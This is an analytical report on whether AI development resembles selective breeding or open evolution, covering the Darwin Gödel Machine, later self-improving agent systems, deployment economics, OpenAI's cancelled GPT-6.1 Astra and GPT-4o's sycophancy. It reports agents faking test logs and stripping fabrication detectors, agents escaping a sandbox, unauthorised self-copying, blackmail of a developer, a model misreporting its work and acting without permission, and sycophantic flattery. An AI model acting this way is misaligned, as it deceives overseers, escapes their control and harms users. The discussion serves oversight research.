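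The circularity objection is sound when applied to the origin of selfishness. But some deceptive behaviour could come from the human text that Drexler describes, and breeding could then change how often it appears. A lab that removes every model it catches deceiving people selects for honesty, but also for deception that its tests miss. Which effect is larger depends on how good the tests are.

### Can many firms breed something nobody chose?

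Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competing developers can produce results that none of them intended. They still distinguish this from blind selection because intelligent people make each choice. Boudry points out that many independent breeders, often choosing without much thought, produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan.

Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases in which people favour certain animals or plants without intending to change the breed. An owner who keeps the best guard dog foresees what that dog will do, but may not think about what dogs will be like in a hundred years. AI companies are often in a similar position. Each can predict, imperfectly, how a model will serve its business, but nobody chooses the overall mix of models that results.

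Suppose ten firms each keep whichever agent completes the most tasks, and agents that ignore requests to stop complete slightly more. Each firm makes a sensible choice for itself, but after several rounds most agents ignore requests to stop, which no firm wanted. The fitness is still imposed, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, and the firms could remove the advantage by rejecting agents that fail a shutdown test. But a firm that did this alone might lose customers, so the firms might need a common rule.

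The choices of competing firms count as directed selection, but each firm's foresight covers only what it is trying to get. Whether AI becomes docile depends on what buyers reward and on whether the people who bear the risks have any say, so directed selection alone doesn't show that it will.

Even a breeder who controls reproduction may not have chosen a particular trait. Farmers benefit from large grains, but an analysis of ancient grain cited by Lord and colleagues suggests that these arose because seedlings competed with one another in cultivated ground, not because early farmers selected for them. People had created the fields, but a plant's success there depended partly on competition with other plants. Being hard to switch off, Hendrycks's example, could similarly keep an AI in use without making it any better at its job.

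### A conditional reassurance

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI evolution could become dangerous. They would expect animal-like drives, including resistance to being switched off, to emerge if AI systems competed for survival and reproduction over many generations without human control. They borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army building a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more of their own kind. The robots' fitness inside the park would be implicit, even though people had built it.

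Working on the paper together made Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AI, though other AI disasters still concern him, while Boudry came to take the evolutionary danger more seriously. In 2026 Boudry still described AI as thoroughly domesticated, but he thought self-replicating systems would plausibly get loose at some point, by accident or because someone released them deliberately, and he supported a ban on releasing them.

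## The case that AI is moving from breeding toward an open ecology

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a position between Hendrycks and Boudry. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), they accept that people still breed AI systems. But they think current research is loosening that control, and that AI could come to evolve much as Tierra's programs did. Boudry notes that they don't go as far as Hendrycks, who claims this is already happening.

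The researchers use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. They think crossing that threshold may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

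### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In the paper's breeder scenario, people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The scenarios match imposed and implicit fitness fairly well, but they differ in who controls reproduction as well as in who sets the criteria.

People can control whether programs get copied without setting the criterion that determines which ones do. In Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation of self-copying programs, fitness was implicit, yet Ray could have switched the computer off at any time. "Moving toward an ecosystem" could therefore mean that people are losing control of the criterion or of the copying, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

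Most evolutionary methods in today's AI development fit the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several that the paper discusses. Promptbreeder improves the instructions given to a model by repeatedly varying and selecting them. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs out of basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. The paper acknowledges that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe while people keep a breeder's control, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports, but it expresses doubt that this control will last.

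### Livestock, chess programs and general agents

Farmers bred animals for milk or meat, and a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. But AI developers mostly want systems that think better. Boudry quotes the PNAS paper's warning that selection for cognitive capacity risks "closing the very gap that enables human control".

If more capable variants also tend to be harder to control, developers who copy the capable ones will lower average controllability, even if nobody wants that. Charging agents by the token had a similar side effect in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where it lowered accuracy.

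Developers can counteract this by also selecting for obedience, as animal breeders did, so the contrast with livestock is less sharp than the paper suggests. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself observes that thousands of years of breeding made domestic species more controllable. The outcome for AI depends on whether developers can recognise and select for controllability as effectively as they select for ability.

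Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for cognitive capacity for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and would arise only if someone programmed it in or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it.

The example of chess programs is a good reply to the view that skill brings ambition, but it is much weaker evidence about control. A chess program can only choose moves, so playing better doesn't help it get around its operators' controls. A general agent writes code, runs commands and talks to people, and getting better at these tasks can help it get around those controls. For example, an agent that improves at finding flaws in software also improves at finding flaws in the software that confines it.

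Such an agent might break through a barrier without any desire to escape, simply because the barrier was in the way of its task. A reader commenting on a later essay by Boudry described such a case, in which agents running OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader called this functional self-preservation. That goes too far, since agents can break out without any selection for survival, but the chess comparison does not cover what these agents did.

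### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The two sides disagree most directly about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead.

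Each agent is a body of Python code that directs a language model in programming tasks. The code evolves, but the language model stays the same. The first agent had only a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chances rise with its benchmark score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has, but they never reach zero.
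2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks. If it passes this stage, it faces 50 more, and the best agents in one of the two experiments went on to a 200-task test.
4. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

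After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Progress was slower when the researchers kept the agent that did the rewriting fixed, and also when they removed the archive. The archive helped because some useful changes first appeared in agents that scored worse than their parents.

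### Ecology or breeding?

The PNAS paper describes this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem because the process improves the system's coding capacity as well as its benchmark results. In Lewontin's terms, the population now produces its own variation and gets better at producing it. Boudry replies that people set the benchmarks, that benchmark success largely determines which agents get to reproduce, and that none reproduces in the wild.

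Boudry is right about the criterion, but not quite right that people's benchmarks determine which agents the system discards. An agent that scores low but can still edit code stays in the archive and may have offspring later. The rule for entering the archive is the only part of the design that resembles implicit fitness, because it requires little more than the ability to keep producing descendants. But it is a weak filter. An agent's number of descendants still depends on its scores, and the agents cannot change the program that selects them.

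The agents sometimes interfered with the scoring. Sakana AI helped build the system, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes an agent that faked a log to make it look as if its code had passed tests it never ran. The researchers then introduced a score that penalised such fabrication. Some agents solved the problem, but others removed the markers used to detect fabrication, despite instructions not to, and one of these got a perfect score.

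The researchers caught this because the archive records every change. The episode resembles Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, but here the agents disabled part of the measure. A breeder whose animals can alter the scales has less control over the criterion, even though the breeder still decides which ones to breed.

### How much later systems take over

The original system used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should try to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure as well. Some agents added a memory that carried lessons from one generation to the next. The researchers then gave evolved agents the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the median score of the best new agents rose from 0 to 0.63, while an unevolved agent typically made no progress in the same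 number of rounds.

The agents still could not change how the system chose parents or evaluated them, although the researchers have run preliminary experiments that let agents edit parent selection. The researchers warn that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

Evaluation has started to change too. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student, explains in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that a test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it", so a fixed test limits how good an agent can become. To get past that limit, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues evolved AI evaluators alongside the agents they score (*The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, 2026).

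One evaluator stays unchanged for a while and scores every agent, while rival evaluators evolve in parallel. A rival replaces it only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers or human judgements. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, this method produced an agent that passed 82.1 per cent of the tasks reserved for final testing, compared with 75.0 per cent for an agent from a search with fixed evaluators.

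Coding agents in that system also still faced ordinary tests. There was no benchmark for writing scientific papers, so an evolved AI reviewer scored the writers. Human judgement affected the writers only indirectly, because the system checked its reviewers against real accept and reject decisions. Boudry's point that people set the benchmarks still holds for that check, but no longer for the scores the writers receive.

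| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes new variants? | The agents | The agents | The agents |
| Who decides what to try improving? | Agents, by a fixed procedure | The agents | The agents |
| What scores the variants? | Fixed benchmarks | Fixed tests and human judgements | Fixed tests, plus evolved evaluators checked against fixed examples |
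| What picks the parents? | A fixed program | A fixed program in the main experiments | A fixed program |

The PNAS paper's claim about the direction of research therefore has some support. In a little over a year, developers handed agents more of the search for improvements and then part of the scoring. They have given up much less control over reproduction, since none of these agents copies itself unless the surrounding program triggers it. Open-weight models give the paper a better example of losing that control, because anyone can download, copy and modify them.

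### The dispute over how near the danger is

PNAS published a letter from Boudry in July 2026, together with a reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the three had overstated how close it was. He particularly disliked their question about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". He argued that the ancestors of the Covid virus had spent hundreds of millions of years in the wild under selection for spreading, while people have domesticated AI for its entire history.

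In their reply, Müller and colleagues clarify that their comparison meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble.

As more direct evidence, the reply cites cases of AI systems replicating themselves without explicit prompting and making unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

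That is evidence that the means of escape exist, which makes Boudry's "total domestication" seem too reassuring. It does not yet show that a population is evolving, because copies would also have to vary, last and compete over many rounds. The April paper was more cautious on this point. According to The Brighter Side of News, it said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that people still maintained them.

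The two sides also differ over how many generations self-preservation would take to evolve. Boudry speaks of thousands or even millions. The PNAS paper predicts that AI would need far fewer because it can pass on what it has learned and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. According to Open Forum, a language model might even work out which abilities it needs to survive and find code that provides them. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores in 80 rounds, so evolution by deliberate rewriting can be quick. But its agents were pursuing a target set by people, so the result is weak evidence of how fast self-preservation would evolve if nobody asked for it.

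### Precaution

Since nobody can settle the timing, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that if society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

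Boudry objects that this covers the dangers of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. He blames precaution for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution in countries that burned fossil fuels when they could have used nuclear power. He adds that when Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, they left people exposed to Covid, which caused more clots than the vaccine did.

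Boudry's objection is stronger against the worst-case rule than against the Rio Declaration, which already limits itself to cost-effective measures. He also acknowledges that Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, allows an "anti-catastrophe principle" when harm would be extreme and irreversible. Boudry still questions whether AI experts understand what a system needs to have goals, which he considers partly a matter for biologists and psychologists. This argument is awkward here because two of the three people he is answering are evolutionary biologists.

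The two sides disagree less about policy than about principle. Both want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, which would have little downside for society. The PNAS paper also calls for absolute, centralised human control over all AI reproduction, including review of the small add-ons and merged models that developers share. Those measures would burden a great deal of harmless work, so the downsides that Boudry wants to count matter much more there.

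A second letter to PNAS proposes a way to make the dispute less dependent on intuition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would have regulators ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties:

- It can replicate or create new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit.
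- It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, a market or sheer survival.
- It has access to an environment such as a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but so does a breeder's stock. Only independent replication and access to the outside world would distinguish an open ecology from breeding, and the machine has no independent replication and only restricted access. Several of the limits that Rana and Singh propose concern these two properties. They would forbid agents to obtain cloud computing on their own or to deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke any variant.

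## Developers, deployment share and the choice of which models are copied

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses one written rule to pick parents from a single archive. With a commercial AI model, researchers, safety testers, managers and customers all affect how widely a company copies it and whether later models inherit anything from it.

### From training run to withdrawal

The details differ between companies, but a typical model goes through six choices.

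1. **Checkpoint choice.** Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers save its parameters at intervals. These saved versions are called checkpoints. Researchers may try several kinds of further training on the same checkpoint, compare the results on benchmarks, and keep the best. The research team is the selector here.
2. **Internal use.** Managers decide whether employees can use the model before the public does. Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of one of its most advanced models in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
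3. **Release tests.** Safety and product staff test the model, and executives decide whether to sell it.
4. **Serving compute.** The company loads copies of the released model onto its chips and adds more as demand grows. Customers choose how much to use it, but the company sets the price, picks the default model in its apps and divides the chips between models.
5. **Reuse in a successor.** Researchers decide what the next model takes from this one, such as its parameters, its design, its training data or text it has written.
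6. **Withdrawal.** The company stops serving the model, usually because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. It can keep the parameters, so a withdrawn model need not be lost.

People control reproduction at every step, so this is a breeder regime. Boudry and Friederich quote Pedro Domingos's prediction that systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" will multiply over the generations, but "us" includes selectors who want different things. A trait that pleases customers can worry safety staff, and one that pleases researchers can make the model too expensive to serve. Which traits spread depends partly on which selector makes the final decision.

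### Market share as a measure of fitness

Customers have most influence at the fourth step, where models compete for deployment share, the fraction of all AI use that goes to each. Suppose the use of model i is n_i and grows at rate f_i, so that dn_i/dt = f_i n_i. Its share s_i is n_i divided by the total for all models. Differentiating that fraction gives the replicator equation:

ds_i/dt = s_i (f_i − f̄)

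f̄ is the share-weighted average growth rate. A model gains share if its use grows faster than this average and loses share if its use grows more slowly. The equation is the continuous version of the formula for q_i′ used earlier to derive the Price equation.

In an invented market with three models, the average growth rate starts at 7.2 per cent a month:

| Model | Share at start | Growth in use per month | Initial change in share per month | Share after 12 months |
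|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | −3.1 points | 14% |
| B | 30% | 10% | +0.8 points | 18% |
| C | 10% | 30% | +2.3 points | 68% |

Use of model A grows every month, yet A loses most of its share. Model B's share rises at first, peaks at about 31 per cent after three months, and then declines, although B itself has not changed. As model C gains share, it raises the average that B has to beat.

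The equation applies even though none of these models copies itself, because it only requires a model's use to grow in proportion to its existing use. That is plausible for AI, since existing customers recommend a model to others and build products around it, and their payments help to buy the chips that serve new customers.

A model's growth doesn't always depend on its previous share, though. If a company makes a model the default in a popular app, its use jumps overnight whatever its share was before. We can still work out f_i afterwards, but then the equation only describes what happened, as the Price equation does. Growth rates are also unlikely to hold steady for a year. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month. A company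 can also cut even a popular model's share to zero in a day by withdrawing it.

### Running copies and leaving descendants

A model with a large share has many instances, meaning copies running at the same time. These are not offspring in the evolutionary sense, because their parameters are identical, which leaves no variation for selection to act on, and an instance normally passes nothing on when it shuts down. Running more instances is similar to the growth of cells inside an animal's body, one of Boudry and Friederich's examples of a marginal Darwinian process, in that the body gets bigger without reproducing.

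A model leaves descendants when later models inherit from it. Market share and descendants often go together, because companies tend to build on what sells, but a model can have either without the other. A company might sell a model to millions of people and then base its next one on a different line of research. It might also use a model it never releases to write the training data for every model it releases afterwards, which would give the unreleased model many descendants but no market share.

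Hendrycks worries about models that are hard to switch off. A company whose operations depend on an old model may keep it running for years, which gives the model a lasting deployment share. But unless developers also build new models from it, the trait of being hard to switch off persists in one product without spreading through the population of models.

### OpenAI culls a variant

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI's tests found that it had got worse in other ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when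 this might be unsafe.

Boudry and Friederich would expect this from domestication. Like a breeder, OpenAI found a bad trait and withheld the model despite its other merits. This also contradicts any claim that competition always forces developers to put performance first. However, Zeff calls the case rare, and OpenAI already had three new models on the market, so it gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

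Customers would also dislike these faults. Someone who pays an agent to do a job wants to know whether it did the job, so safety and commercial interest were aligned. The case is weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a model that satisfied its customers but harmed other people.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved on "laziness", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. This improvement may be connected with the faults, since a model that gives up less easily could also be less inclined to stop and ask. If so, selecting for persistence would also have produced an unwanted trait, much as selecting for brevity lowered accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

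Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily end a lineage either, because a developer can still use the model in-house and reuse its data or training methods in the next one. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but described the bar for models it ships to users as extremely high. A breeder who wanted to remove a trait from the population would have to control the fifth step as well as the third.

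### What tests of behaviour can miss

Tests of behaviour can miss rare failures, as Müller and colleagues warn, even when no model is deceptive. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tries it on 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, about a hundred of those should end in disaster.

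Deception would make the problem worse, because the bad behaviour would be concentrated where nobody was testing. Boudry and Friederich note that developers are widely expected to build models with "situational awareness", or some grasp of what they are, how people trained them and how they affect the world. Such models would be more useful, but also better able to recognise the criteria and meet them without having the trait.

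Their circularity objection applies to a model that cheats in order to survive, but a model can also pass a test misleadingly without that motive. Training may have taught it to behave well in situations that look like tests. Digital organisms too simple to have motives have also evolved to act differently when tested.

Suppose that ten of 100 candidate models deceive people and that tests expose five of them. The developer culls those five, which leaves five deceivers among 95 models, or about 5 per cent. If the survivors' descendants are like them, running the same tests again removes no more deceivers.

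The share of deceptive models then depends on whether deception helps them get copied at some other step. If they leave as many descendants as the honest models, their share stays at 5 per cent. If they leave 10 per cent more in each generation, perhaps because they report success on tasks they never finished, their share reaches about 12 per cent after ten generations and half after about thirty.

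The example assumes that developers never improve their tests. In practice, the outcome depends on whether they find better tests faster than deception spreads. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging because OpenAI's tests caught the dishonesty before release. But it also shows that deceptive behaviour can increase from one model to the next without anyone choosing it, and the public doesn't hear about the cases that tests miss.

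Müller and colleagues see a further danger in deception by agents that can act in the world, because they think it gives AI leverage over people. They cite a report of an agent that blackmailed a software developer. Leverage could help a system gain other abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary and inherit traits, and breeders would then no longer control its reproduction. This goes well beyond evading a test. A single case of blackmail shows that an agent can put pressure on someone, but controlling its own reproduction would take much more.

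### When AI helps to build its successor

So far, people have chosen which models are copied. But AI now does a growing share of the research behind new models, including some of the work of choosing between them.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration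 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires that progress run at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and that research automation plausibly explain the difference. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has probably already met it.

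These figures measure speed, not who does the selecting. When an AI writes code faster for a human research team, people still do the selecting, but the AI takes over some of it if it decides which experiments to pursue, grades the candidate models or picks the data that will shape the next one. The line between the two isn't sharp. Companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, and this filtering helps determine what the next model learns. People can still read the code and overrule it, but this becomes harder as the amount of such work grows.

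Boudry and Friederich argued in 2024 that if AI systems directed their own improvement, the process would be no more "blind" than selective breeding by humans, because an intelligent system would plan which features to develop, keep and remove. They also suggested that natural selection would weaken further as intelligence grew, because they doubted that a superintelligent AI would submit to a bumbling process of unguided evolution.

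Selection of this kind would probably not be blind, but foresight is reassuring only if we know whose purposes it serves. Dogs became docile because their breeders wanted docile dogs, and an AI that bred its own successors might select for other traits. Fitness would still be imposed, but by an AI instead of a human. It could also become more implicit without anyone planning it. If a model that grades candidates tends to give higher scores to those that resemble it, candidates will be copied more for resembling the grader, whatever else they are good for.

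*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats the same prospect as a danger. The essay, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. In passages that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Amodei describes a spectrum from routine uses, such as the data filters, to models that build their successors "without any human intervention and understanding". He thinks AI can't yet do the latter but may soon. To separate the two, he suggests that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

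Amodei's concern is largely compatible with the two philosophers' argument that intelligence would guide an AI's choices. He worries about people losing their place in the process, however intelligent those choices are. A waiting period gives people time to examine a model before it influences what comes next, and keeps them in the role of selector at the fifth step of the life cycle, which ordinary release tests don't cover.

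A fixed wait also limits the number of generations. If every model builds the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Boudry thinks dangerous self-preservation might need a thousand generations, which would take 38 years at 26 a year, though Müller and colleagues expect it to need far fewer. The limit has little effect as long as training a model takes months, and researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. It would matter more if AI cut the time between generations to a few weeks.

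Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei calls a first small step. Häggström, who thinks the company should stop altogether, calculates that if we are six generations away from losing control, the policy would delay that by 84 days. He invented the number of generations, but he is right that two weeks is a short time to find a fault that a model shows rarely or only outside tests.

### Selection among firms

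Häggström also complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. The Straits Times likewise attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Customers and investors select among developers, just as developers select among models, and these two levels of selection can push in opposite directions.

Suppose two firms each have half the market. The careful firm's models score 0.8 on willingness to accept correction and the hasty firm's score 0.4, so the average in use is 0.6. Both firms then cull their worst variants and raise their scores by 0.05, but the hasty firm's faster releases win it 70 per cent of the market. The average falls to 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.45, or 0.57, even though both firms' models improved. In the terms of the Price equation, changes within the firms added 0.05 and selection between them subtracted 0.08.

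Selection among firms is closer to implicit fitness than selection among models, because no breeder decides how common careless firms should be. A firm that earns more can train and serve more models, whatever practices made it successful, and its rivals may copy those practices. Much of Hendrycks's case makes more sense when applied to firms, because it then doesn't require any model to be selfish or any developer to want selfish models. But selection among firms is a poor example of Darwinian evolution, since only a handful compete at the frontier, they rarely give rise to new firms, and luck or a single clever hire may matter more than how careful they are.

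The direction of this selection is also debatable. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. If so, caution could spread by imitation. But the evidence is the recollection of an executive who benefits from the story, and customers won't necessarily pay for a practice that attracts engineers.

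Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, since a leading firm has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. He argues that a few lightly regulated companies chasing market share and investors' money will produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation has to change what the market rewards.

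Amodei's proposals are closer to his critic's view on this point than the argument suggests. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), they would let a government agency or licensed outsiders block both releases and internal training. This would add a selector that no firm controls. A careful developer would also no longer lose ground by waiting if its rivals had to wait too. However, this protection would apply only where the law does, and Amodei puts the American companies' lead over China at six to twelve months at most.

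## User adoption and what people's choices reward

AI firms compete for customers, so the chatbots people choose influence which models developers build next. Few users think about this effect when they choose. They want help with an email or someone to talk to.

### One breeder, many breeders or an environment?

Darwin distinguished unconscious selection, as when an owner keeps the best guard dog, from methodical selection, in which a breeder chooses parents in order to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich describe how Darwin used unconscious selection as a stepping stone in *On the Origin of Species*. Readers who accepted that people could transform a breed without meaning to would find it easier to believe that nature could do so without anyone choosing. Darwin also thought human and natural selection would produce different results, because people select for their own good, while natural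 selection works only for the good of the organism.

Developers select methodically when they train a model to meet a specification, while users mostly select unconsciously. Someone who presses the thumbs-up button under an answer means only to approve of that answer, but the company may use the click to train the next model.

Whether millions of users act as one breeder depends on what the company does with their choices. If it combines their ratings to train a single model, they act as one breeder, though one without a plan. If users pick between rival products or adapt a model to their own needs, they are more like the independent farmers who produced medieval crops. If a company keeps whichever models people use most, without asking why, users are closer to an environment in which some models thrive and others don't.

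Combining ratings also removes variety. If half of users prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, their preferences cancel out in the average. But if 55 per cent of ratings favour whichever answer agrees with the user more, that preference survives, and training pushes the model towards agreeing with everybody. Dog breeders produced many breeds because they kept separate lines, whereas people who rate the same chatbot are all shaping one model.

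### Three things adoption can reward

Hendrycks's list of traits that help an AI spread includes being useful, only seeming useful and being hard to switch off. All of these can increase use, and a count of users doesn't distinguish between them. The difference lies in what users would do if they knew more or could start again:

- **Real usefulness.** The user would still choose the model after checking its work.
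- **Apparent usefulness.** The user is satisfied, but wouldn't be after checking.
- **Dependence.** The user would choose something else if starting afresh, but stays because leaving is costly or painful. This can make a company reluctant to retire the model.

Dependence can increase a product's use without attracting more new users. Suppose two chatbots each gain 1,000 users a month. One loses 10 per cent of its users every month, while the other, which people find hard to leave, loses 2 per cent. The first levels off at 10,000 users and the second at 50,000, because at those sizes as many people leave each month as join. A company that judged them by use alone would copy the second. But people also stay with products they have good reason to like, so low turnover doesn't prove dependence.

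### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been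 limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't say how much the clicks alone contributed.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and with the small number of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' approval and released the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April.

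Users' clicks influenced which answers GPT-4o's training reinforced, and users' approval in a trial then persuaded OpenAI to release the updated model. Both steps favoured answers that seemed useful. The trial couldn't easily catch the model's sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People often rate an answer before acting on it, when bad advice can still seem good.

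OpenAI promised to block future releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good. In Darwin's terms, it had let unconscious selection by users override methodical selection by its staff, and it now put the staff's selection first.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether than to withdraw one update. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring the model back for paying customers. He said OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). He also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

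Two studies examined what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and 27 per cent described an emotional bond. One user felt that their companion, Rui, would no longer be Rui on any other model.

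Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used an AI model to classify 61,846 posts written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or the relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 2 per cent of the posts with classifiable content were mainly about switching to something else.

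Both studies draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when unhappy customers leave, and voice, when they complain. Exit reduces a model's share of use, while voice puts pressure on the people who decide which models to keep. The #keep4o users mostly chose voice.

Users' posts about losing GPT-4o suggest dependence but don't establish it. They came only from people who cared enough to post, and those in Wu's sample posted about ten times each on average. Some may have been right that GPT-4o suited them better. Others objected to how OpenAI had removed it. In Lai's sample, 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts.

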